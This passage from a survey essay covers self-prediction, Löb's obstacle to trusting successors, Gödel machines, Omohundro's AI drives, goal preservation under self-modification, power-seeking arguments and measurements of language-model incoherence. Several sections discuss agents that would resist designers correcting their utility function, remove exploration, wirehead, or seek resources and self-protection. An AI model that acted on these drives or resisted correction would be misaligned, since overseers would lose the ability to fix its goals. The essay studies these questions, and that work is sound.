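Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi instead claimed that people can't assign probabilities to their own options while still choosing between them. Philosophers call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines two arguments for it, one of which depends on linking probabilities to bets.

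In a hypothetical example of the betting argument, a diner slightly prefers fish to steak and would give up $2 to have the fish. A friend offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders the steak. With the ticket, ordering the steak would leave her $8 better off, less the ticket's price, so she should pay up to $8 for it. That price would normally indicate an 80 per cent probability that she will order the steak. But if the ticket paid $100, she should pay up to $98, which would indicate 98 per cent, even though she prefers fish without the ticket. She should also pay up to $10 for a $10 ticket on the fish, so the probabilities of her two options would add up to more than 100 per cent.

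The other argument is that such probabilities would not help an agent choose. Learning that she is 70 per cent likely to order the fish gives the diner no reason to order it.

Rabinowicz thinks that deliberation need not crowd out self-prediction. The diner's case seems to show only that a bet is a bad way to measure what she expects, because buying the ticket changes what she will order. She may remember having the fish on nine of her last ten visits, and it would be odd if reading the menu stopped her from expecting anything. Levi defended the thesis that deliberation does crowd out prediction in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for that thesis and suggests several uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices while deliberating. An agent betting on whether Newcomb's predictor was right seems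 to need them, since the way the agent is leaning is evidence about what the predictor predicted. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price say that the thesis has a valid core, but that some of the dispute comes from different uses of terms such as "credence".

Deciding and predicting seem to be different ways of knowing what one will do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You predict that you will go, but you haven't decided to. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects to go, but their expectation is based on their reasons for walking rather than on evidence that they will.

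### Approving a successor without foreseeing its acts

The thesis is about the choice an agent is making now. A later choice can also be hard to predict, because the agent may not yet have the knowledge or skill to work out what it will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The agent cannot foresee everything such a successor will do, just as a chess novice cannot foresee Kasparov's moves.

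A reference article also called *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it would play to win and play well. They were better placed than the novice because they could examine the procedure instead of relying on past results.

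An agent approving its own successor would need a similar argument. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why standard Bayesian decision theory doesn't supply one. The theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, which Savage complained about in the case of the digit of π. Under that assumption, the agent's successor would have nothing left to work out.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. Suppose the van driver has two routes to choose from tomorrow, each independently equally likely to bring in $80 or $100. If she fixes her route tonight, she makes $90 on average. If she waits until morning and always picks the better one, she averages $95, because she gets $80 only when both routes are poor, which happens one time in four. If she instead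 picks the better route with probability c when the routes differ, she averages 85 + 10c dollars by waiting. She should therefore trust herself to choose in the morning if c is more than a half.

If a driver distrusts her future self and fixes her route tonight, anyone who hears about it can predict where she will drive. Neither she nor an observer can predict the route yet if she trusts herself enough to leave the choice until later, although both can predict her average earnings.

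### Löb's theorem

The driver needs only good odds. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that require proof. Picture a program that pays a firm's bills. It makes a payment only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the payment is safe, which means that it won't overdraw the account. The program can hand over to a faster one that uses T and follows the same rule. The faster program will make payments that the first one can't foresee, so the first needs a general argument that they will be safe. The natural one goes like this:

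1. The successor makes a payment only if T proves that the payment is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Every payment the successor makes is therefore safe.

The first program can prove step 1 by examining the successor's code. It can't prove step 2, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system T that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P.

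When P is "this payment is safe", T can prove "if T proves that this payment is safe, then it is safe" only if T can prove that the payment is safe. The program can therefore rely on the successor's proof only where it could have found a proof of its own, so it must still check payments one by one. If T proved step 2 for every statement, it would prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. Every statement follows from that, including that every payment is safe, so a program that could prove step 2 would have a useless proof system.

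The proof of the theorem is short. Gödel showed how to write sentences that refer to themselves, so let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". We can then reason inside T:

1. Assume that T proves L.
2. T then also proves that it proves L, because T can check proofs.
3. L and "T proves L" together imply P, so T proves P.
4. By our supposition, P is true.
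5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves L, then P. This is L itself, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T proves L, P follows by the same steps.

The bill-paying program would have as much trouble approving an exact copy of itself, or its own decisions next week, as it has approving a faster successor. The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions that the proof uses, so they become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

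### Ways round the obstacle

The bill-paying program could approve a successor that uses T if it used a stronger system itself, such as T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But that successor could approve only a program that uses a still weaker system. A firm with ten systems, each strong enough to justify trusting the next one down, could replace its program nine times.

An agent might instead assume that its future selves are reliable. *Embedded Agency* warns that such agents tend to put tasks off forever, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. If the firm has a bill with no due date, its program can reason each morning that tomorrow's program will make sure the bill gets paid. Tomorrow's program reasons the same way, and the firm never pays. When *Embedded Agency* appeared, the positive results covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficing.

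Another way around the problem is to give up certainty. As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that reasons this way needs probabilities for statements that it could in principle prove or refute but hasn't yet. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning these probabilities.

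Logical induction works like a market in which simple programs trade tickets that each pay $1 if some mathematical statement is true. A ticket's price is the probability assigned to the statement. A ticket on "this remote digit of π is 7" might cost 10 cents until somebody computes the digit. No trader with limited computing time may be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If tickets on 7 kept selling for 20 cents and only one digit in ten turned out to be 7, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them, so the prices have to adjust. Savage's bettor can therefore be unsure of the digit without being irrational by this standard.

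A reasoner whose prices meet the condition also comes to have a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if it supposes that its price for a statement will be above 70 cents at some later date, its present price on that supposition is in the long run at least about 70 cents. It doesn't have to know the later price or how it will arrive at it. Abram Demski's 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* reports a limited result on self-trust for a decision theory based on logical induction.

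### Agents that would keep their own procedure

A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next, like tiles. Demski and colleagues sketch some tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, which has two versions.

The newer version chooses a complete policy in advance. For any policy that involves rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already planned every response. That is unrealistic for a powerful agent, and it means the agent never has to trust its future self to act in ways it didn't foresee.

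The older version works out the best response to one observation at a time. This leaves it uncertain about its other choices, and it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If r is the probability it gives to pressing red the other time, the expected payoff in dollars is 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green. It will press red whenever r is more than two-thirds, so it could end up with $5 when $10 was available.

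The theorem for the older version therefore assumes that such problems don't arise. It also assumes that rewriting can change the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent knows it will follow the theory but not which acts the theory will select. The most demanding assumption is that the agent expects at least as much value from leaving a later choice open as from the best combination of acts it could fix now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

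The driver would have to assume that leaving the route open is worth at least $90. But that is nearly the same as assuming that she trusts herself, so the theorem only partly explains where trust comes from. It does show that an agent can have reason to keep its procedure without foreseeing its acts, provided it can predict their results very well.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken this assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, the advantage it sees in rewriting itself is also at most ε. The manuscript argues that under certain conditions a learning agent's average error tends to zero. The agent could still make large mistakes, as long as they become rare, and the proofs need independent checking. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) doesn't try to fully certify a successor and requires only approximate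 trust over a limited period.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. As *The Self-Improvement Problem* recounts, it can rewrite any part of its own code once a built-in proof searcher has proved that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search with the present code. The searcher starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, code, goal and surroundings, and runs while another part of the machine does its ordinary work.

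Suppose a machine earns $10 an hour and has 100 hours left. It has found a rewrite that would raise its earnings to $12 an hour, and in 10 hours it would find one that would raise them to $15. Each rewrite takes an hour to install, during which the machine earns nothing.

| Plan | Total earnings |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | $1,000 |
| Install the first rewrite and stop searching | $1,188 |
| Wait and install only the second | $1,435 |
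| Install the first, keep searching and install the second | $1,443 |

The first rewrite is worth making only if it leaves the search running. To judge a rewrite, the machine therefore has to consider which later rewrites that change would allow or prevent.

Each of Mongin's programmes leaves out the resources needed to use the rule it selects, so there is always another programme above it. The Gödel machine collapses these levels into one by making a single comparison that includes the time it spends searching, the resources the rewrite uses and the effects on all later rewrites, even those that would replace the searcher. Schmidhuber argued that any rewrite the machine makes is therefore the best choice available, given its axioms. But the designer still has to choose those axioms and the order in which the machine looks for proofs, so part of the regress moves to the designer, as it does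 with bounded optimality.

Several things limit the proofs the machine can find. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of the kind it needs cannot prove some true statements, and one of these may be that a certain rewrite would help. The axioms may also contain too little about the machine's surroundings. A machine driving a van could not prove that ringing the traffic service is worthwhile if its axioms didn't include how reliable the service is. And a proof may exist but take longer to find than the time the machine has left.

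Löb's theorem can prevent the machine from justifying a replacement for its proof searcher. A faster searcher is useful because it will find good rewrites sooner, but to prove that those rewrites will be good, the machine needs to show that what the new searcher proves is true. If both searchers use the same formal system, the machine may be unable to show this, even though the new searcher would only find the same proofs faster.

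Proof can also serve a more modest purpose. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that if a system's changes to itself have to carry proofs, we can establish facts about it even though it modifies itself. The bill-paying program could then adopt any new code that came with a proof that it would never overdraw the account, without having to prove that the code was the best available. (Some later systems test their rewrites instead of proving anything about them.)

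A Gödel machine runs the code its designer gave it until it finds a proof that a rewrite would raise its expected utility. Until then, an observer with a copy of the code can predict what it will do. If such proofs are hard to find, the machine may never rewrite itself. An observer who accepts the machine's axioms can also be confident that any rewrite will raise its expected utility, but would have to run the same search to learn when the rewrite will come and what the machine will do afterwards.

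## Whether self-improvement leads to the steady pursuit of a goal

A Gödel machine makes only the changes to itself that it can prove useful. Omohundro thinks that all self-improving systems, whatever their design, would end up choosing in the same way. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he grants that such a system may at first seem extremely unpredictable, because someone who understands today's version may not understand tomorrow's. But he argues that the changes would all tend in one direction, a claim he developed in the conference paper *The basic AI drives* (2008).

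### Omohundro's argument

We can set out the argument in six steps:

1. An agent that chooses inconsistently wastes resources such as time, energy and money.
2. An agent that examines itself in order to improve will notice the waste.
3. It can change itself to stop the waste.
4. It will want to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.
5. An agent that no longer wastes resources in this way maximises expected utility.
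6. An agent that maximises expected utility will protect its utility function, because a later version with a different one would work towards something else.

If all six are true, a self-improving agent will come to pursue one goal steadily.

Omohundro's example of waste is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person will keep driving around the bay even if nobody is running a money pump. Inconsistent beliefs can cost money too. Suppose a bettor thinks a horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of not winning. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so she spends $1.20 to get $1 back.

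For the second step, he compares self-improvement with evolution. A male bird once attacked its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for hours, and came back every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it removes only the weaknesses that animals' surroundings expose. A self-improving agent can look for weaknesses that have never yet harmed it.

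An agent that steadily pursues a goal would be predictable from that goal. Omohundro says observers can predict what it will do by looking for the action that most increases its expected utility. Its decision procedure might become harder to follow, though, because he expects such systems to speed up their programs in ways no human programmer would think of. He also thinks an observer could predict some behaviour without knowing the goal, because almost any such agent would use its resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new ways to succeed. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says agents will follow them unless their goals give them a reason not to.

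### Whether inconsistent choices have to be wasteful

The first step is most doubtful for agents whose preferences are incomplete rather than cyclical. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but doubts that the threat of sure losses would make them do so. He cites critical work on this question by Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

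Suppose that the job candidate from the money-pump example can't decide between the senior post and the junior one, and that an extra $25 a year for either wouldn't settle it. He has the senior post at $50,025. The head of department lets him exchange it for the junior post, and then exchange that for the senior post at $50,000. He has no preference against either exchange, but if he makes both, he ends up in the same job for $25 a year less.

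He can prevent this by refusing any option that is worse than one he has already given up. Once he has given up the senior post at $50,025, he won't accept it at $50,000, so he stays in the junior post. He still can't rank the two jobs, but no series of offers can leave him with something he likes less than an option he turned down.

This rule makes his choice depend on his past. Gustafsson would therefore reject it as irrational, as he does resolute choice. But Omohundro's first step is about waste, and the rule prevents this waste whether or not following it is rational.

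The candidate is also harder to predict. Suppose two people in the junior post have the same preferences, and both can now have the senior post at $50,000. One of them once gave up the senior post at $50,025, so he will refuse. The other never had it, so he might accept. To predict their choices, an observer needs to know their histories as well as their preferences and options.

One reply is that incomplete preferences make an agent miss opportunities, even if they never cause a sure loss. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro remarks that conflict between rational parts can make an agent irrational as a whole. For example, two partners might run an orchard where one cares only about apples, the other cares only about pears, and either can veto any deal. Each month, a neighbour offers them 3 tonnes of apples for 1 tonne of pears, or 3 tonnes of pears for 1 tonne of apples, with equal probability.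 Each time, one of the partners vetoes the offer.

If the partners agreed in advance to accept both kinds of offer, each would gain 3 tonnes in half the months and lose 1 tonne in the other half, an average gain of 1 tonne a month. Both would want this agreement, and it would make the orchard act as if it had a complete ranking. A single agent that couldn't weigh two aims against each other could adopt the same policy and do better on both aims.

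This is a good reason for an agent to complete its preferences if it expects offers in both directions and can commit itself before it knows which will come next. If the neighbour only wanted pears, the partner who cares about pears would gain nothing by agreeing. The argument also doesn't determine which ranking the agent will adopt. The orchard accepts both offers as long as it values a tonne of pears at more than a third of a tonne of apples and less than 3 tonnes. Suppose the neighbour now offers 3 tonnes of apples for 2 of pears. The orchard will accept if it values the two fruits equally and refuse if it values pears twice as much. An observer who knows only what each partner wants can't tell which it will do.

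### What a utility function rules out

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility can tell an observer very little. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that, at least for an agent that can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function. If π is the policy, let

u(h) = 1 if the latest act in the history h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

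An agent that always follows π gets the highest possible utility. This method gives us a utility function that the bird maximised by flying into the bumper, and another that the driver maximises by circling the bay.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves a similar result for single decisions in which an agent may care about which act it performs as well as what follows. For every available act, infinitely many possible sets of desires make that act better than all the others. If we treat the agent's desires as a random draw, each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With three acts the minimum is 25 per cent, and with four it is 12.5 per cent.

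Omohundro could reply that he means waste by the agent's own standards. The bird presumably wanted to drive away a rival, not to hit bumpers, and a chess robot that cares only about how many games it wins has no reason to drive in circles. This is a fair reply, and maximising expected utility does rule out a lot of behaviour for such a robot. But it does so because we already know that the robot cares about results, not the acts that lead to them. An observer has to learn that from something other than the robot's consistency, such as its design.

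### Whether the agent will repair itself

Omohundro says that a self-improving agent has an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Some irrationalities may therefore not be worth eliminating. Suppose people exploit an agent's cyclical preferences to take $25 from it on an average of one day in 200. Over 1,000 days, it would expect to lose $125. If finding and repairing the fault would take $200 worth of computing time, the agent should leave it alone. If it were exploited one day in 50 instead, it would expect to lose $500 and should make the repair.

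An agent can therefore improve itself as much as is worthwhile and still be inconsistent. This also weakens the contrast with evolution. A self-improving agent may notice a weakness that nobody has exploited, but it has less reason to repair one that others are unlikely to exploit. To predict which inconsistencies will remain, an observer has to know what resources repairs require and which situations the agent is likely to encounter.

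*AI prediction case study 5* tests Omohundro's thesis on people. They are intelligent, but they don't maximise expected utility, they seldom try to become more rational, and some deliberately avoid it. Omohundro supports his thesis by citing the $8 billion that he says people spend on self-improvement. We can't infer much from either observation about agents that can rewrite their own programs, because people can't do anything comparable. But people's indifference to their own inconsistencies suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent want to remove them.

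The sixth step of the argument also creates a problem for the fourth. An agent that wants to protect its goal has a reason to be wary of improving itself. Omohundro warns that a change that subtly altered an agent's goals could make it behave very badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal without the change. An improved version would achieve 120 if it kept the same goal and nothing if it didn't. The change is worth making only if the agent has more than an 83 per cent chance of keeping its goal.

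In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) suggests that self-improvement is less likely than is assumed in most models. How cautious an agent should be depends on how far it can trust its successor, and Löb's theorem creates an obstacle to that trust which could make some agents very cautious. An agent that refused to change would remain predictable from its procedure, so such caution could make an agent easier to predict than Omohundro's self-improver.

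### A satisficer that can rewrite itself

An agent can also turn itself into a maximiser without finding any waste to repair. Suppose a firm hands over its management to a satisficing program, which adopts the first plan it finds with an expected profit of at least $1,500 a day. Carrying on as it is would qualify, with an expected profit of $1,550 a day, and so would rewriting itself as a program that maximises profit, with an expected $2,000.

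Both plans are good enough, so the program has no reason to refuse or prefer the rewrite. It will adopt whichever plan it considers first, so an observer has to know the order of the plans to predict its choice, as with the traveller's list of hotels.

However, the change is easier to make than to reverse. A program that maximises profit won't turn itself back into a satisficer, because that would cost $450 a day. Suppose the original program reviews its plans once a year, and each time has a 1 in 10 chance of considering the rewrite first. After 20 years, the chance that it has become a maximiser is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An observer could be fairly confident about what the program will eventually become, but not about when.

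The firm could try to prevent this by giving the program an upper limit as well, so that it accepts only plans that earn between $1,500 and $1,600. It would then reject a successor that earned $2,000. But it could still accept one that maximised the chance of earning an amount in that range. That successor might put enormous effort into checking its accounts and guarding against rare accidents.

### Whether an agent will keep its goal

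Everitt and colleagues show that whether a self-modifying agent preserves its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an act in the world and the utility function it will have next. Let uₜ be its present utility function, uₜ₊₁ the one it chooses to have next, h the history up to the result of its act, and γ a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

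A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It chooses the act and the new utility function that maximise

E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h)],

where V is the value of all later steps, each judged by the function the agent will have by that time. A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by its present function. It maximises

E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h)],

where Vₜ judges all later steps by uₜ but allows for the fact that the agent will be acting on uₜ₊₁. An "ignorant" agent also judges the future by uₜ, but it assumes that it will go on acting as it now plans, whatever it does to itself.

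One example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command and give itself a utility function that always equals 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, that the program wins 60 per cent of its games, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it typed the command, all moves would have the same utility under its new function, and it would win only 5 per cent of later games.

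| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps its goal |

A utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so winning 60 per cent of games is worth 6. The realistic agent values typing the command at 0.6 for the present game plus 0.9 × 0.5 for all later games.

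Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent always does best by giving itself a goal that anything satisfies. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal by its original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. It can still change its program in other ways, for example to make it run faster. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that modify themselves when they expect neither gain nor loss.

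An observer can therefore still predict a realistic agent's behaviour from its original goal, even after it has rewritten its program. The observer can also predict that a hedonistic agent will change its goal, but not what it will do afterwards, because its new goal makes every act equally good. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its high utility, or might not care whether anyone switched it off.

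So the sixth step of Omohundro's argument holds for agents that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to pursue its goals rationally. Once the chess program stops trying to win, winning is no longer its goal, so it isn't neglecting any of its goals.

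One reply is that the program's goal is still to win when it decides whether to type the command, and typing it is a very bad move by that standard. This seems right for a program that judges its whole future by its present goal. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the realistic agent does this, and don't show that every rational agent has to.

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have reasons to change it. Omohundro describes three such cases:

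- An agent might want its stored utility function to have the value zero for as long as possible, in which case it should rewrite the function.
- If the function takes up a lot of memory, the agent might delete parts that it never expects to need.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent as a deterrent.

Gallow adds the example of an agent that has two buttons and wants to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. The agent should press the left button, because if it refused to change its goal, it would never press that button.

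The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover the deterrent, because it assumes that an agent's changes to itself don't affect how the world responds. This assumption fails when an opponent sees the desire for revenge and backs down. It would also fail in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the agent after it had rewritten itself. The theorem is therefore least useful where other people are trying to predict the agent.

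It also requires the agent to be perfectly rational. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents that sometimes choose the wrong act, have slightly wrong goals, misunderstand their surroundings or discount the future incorrectly. It shows that the ability to self-modify can make their performance deteriorate exponentially. For instance, if each change preserved 99 per cent of an agent's performance, 100 changes would leave it with 37 per cent and 500 with less than 1 per cent. Someone who predicted the agent's behaviour from its original goal might not notice the deterioration at first.

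A realistic agent can also preserve its goal too well. Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If its designers made it try unfamiliar actions occasionally, it may remove this habit, because such experiments usually reduce its expected utility. Its behaviour would then become more regular, but it might never discover that its beliefs about the world were wrong.

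### Predicting an agent whose goal is unknown

Omohundro's drives would let an observer predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim, usually called instrumental convergence. He argued that survival, resources and a few other things help with so many goals that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

But something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same objection to arguments that artificial agents will seek power. Agents have several goals, and they may not be willing to sacrifice all the others for one.

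Gallow tests Bostrom's claim by imagining a rational agent whose desires we know nothing about and treat as a random draw. He finds that such an agent is biased towards keeping its desires. In a simple case, it can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them and be sure to choose *a*. It should change them only if it would rather have *a* with new desires than either *a* or *b* with its present ones. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

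For a similar reason, the agent is biased towards options that lead to more choices later. Suppose it can have only one prize, and must either take today's or wait to choose from four others. It will take today's prize only if it prefers it to the other four, so four times out of five it will wait. But this bias can also favour risking death over staying safe. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, it is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

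The third bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that leave less to chance. This may count against Omohundro's fourth step, because an agent that makes itself more intelligent may not know what it will choose afterwards. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines an agent's power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money or computing power might extend an agent's abilities in roughly this way.

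However, many positions can't be ranked like this. A case adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs has four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or give one outcome a probability of one half, leaving the other three with one sixth each. An agent that is easy to please likes three of the outcomes, and one that is hard to please likes only one. The table shows how likely each is to get an outcome it likes:

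| Agent | If it rules out one outcome | If it makes one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please | 33% | 50% |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome should rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one should favour it. An observer who doesn't know how hard an agent is to please therefore can't predict which kind of power it will want. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

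Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it could already expect to do very well without it or would have to take great risks to get it. He expects instrumental convergence to be less useful for predicting agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking more usually means giving up something else. He also assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. If an agent could be averse enough to seeking power, an observer who didn't know its goal could never be certain that it would take even an option that gave it more power in every respect.

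## What has been measured about deliberation and consistency

Researchers have tested parts of the question on people, on language models and on programs that edit their own code. Most experiments measure how well an agent performs, how closely its choices fit a single ranking, or how much its answers vary. Few directly measure how well an observer could predict the agent.

### People

In the learning model that Thorstad cites, people learn from experience how well each strategy works and choose between strategies accordingly. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) tested an earlier form of this model and found that people quickly learned to choose adaptively between strategies. Their choices fitted the model and contradicted earlier theories of how people pick a strategy. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, concluded that people gradually come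 to use fallible heuristics more rationally.

This kind of learning does not necessarily make behaviour less varied. Suppose a shopper checks her bills, and rounding the prices works best for long bills while exact addition works best for short ones. If she starts by rounding every bill, she will learn to use exact addition for the short ones, and so will use two methods instead of one. An observer who knows only which method works best for each length of bill will mispredict how she checks short bills until she learns, and will predict correctly afterwards.

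Other experiments test whether people's choices fit a ranking at all. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested whether some utility function exists that all of a person's choices maximise. Each subject divided tokens between a blue account and a red one in 25 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a random budget line, which fixed how many tokens of one colour the subject had to give up to get more of the other. The sample was 1,182 Dutch households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog summary of the study.

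Suppose a subject can choose up to 100 blue tokens, up to 50 red ones, or a mixture in which each red token uses as much of her budget as two blue ones. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are swapped, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. Each time, the other mixture would have used only 80 per cent of her budget. If she prefers more tokens to fewer, no ranking of the mixtures fits both choices. The usual consistency score is the largest fraction of each budget that we can keep while removing every contradiction. Her score is 0.8, and a perfectly consistent subject scores 1.

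Scores varied a good deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi and colleagues report that subjects with more education or income were more consistent than those with less, men more than women, and younger subjects more than older ones. Subjects whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This difference changed little when Choi and colleagues added past income, risk tolerance and personality test results to their controls for present income, education and family structure.

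These are correlations, so they don't show that consistency made anyone richer. The experiment also didn't vary how long people thought, so it can't show that deliberating makes a person more consistent.

The score also does not measure how regular a subject's choices are. The subject with a score of 0.8 took twice as many tokens of the more expensive colour both times. If she always does this, an observer who notices can predict all her choices. Another subject might always buy the cheaper colour and toss a coin when the prices are equal. She would score 1, because her choices maximise the total number of tokens, but nobody could predict the choices she makes by coin toss.

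### Bias and variance in language models

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to ask how models fail. A model might make the same mistake every time, as it would if it were consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or it might make a different mistake on each attempt. They split its average error into two parts:

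error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The split is easiest to see in their coding tasks, where each model tried to fix faults in software and unit tests checked the result. A test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Here are three invented models that each attempt a task with two tests many times:

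| Model | Passes first test | Passes second test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Models A and B are equally inaccurate, but an observer who knows their records can forecast A's results every time and B's only half the time. Model C has the highest error-incoherence, although a forecast that it will pass is right nine times in ten. To judge how predictable a model is, an observer therefore needs the variance itself and not its share of the error. (With a single pass-or-fail test the share always equals p, so it rises whenever the model gets better at passing.)

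Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting. In one example, which they chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

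Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts.

Even this doesn't show what happens when a model deliberates more, because the models determined how long each attempt took, and an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. The better test is to raise the model's reasoning budget, a setting for how much it should reason. Raising it made the models more accurate on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. So instructing the models to deliberate more seems, if anything, to have made their errors a little more consistent.

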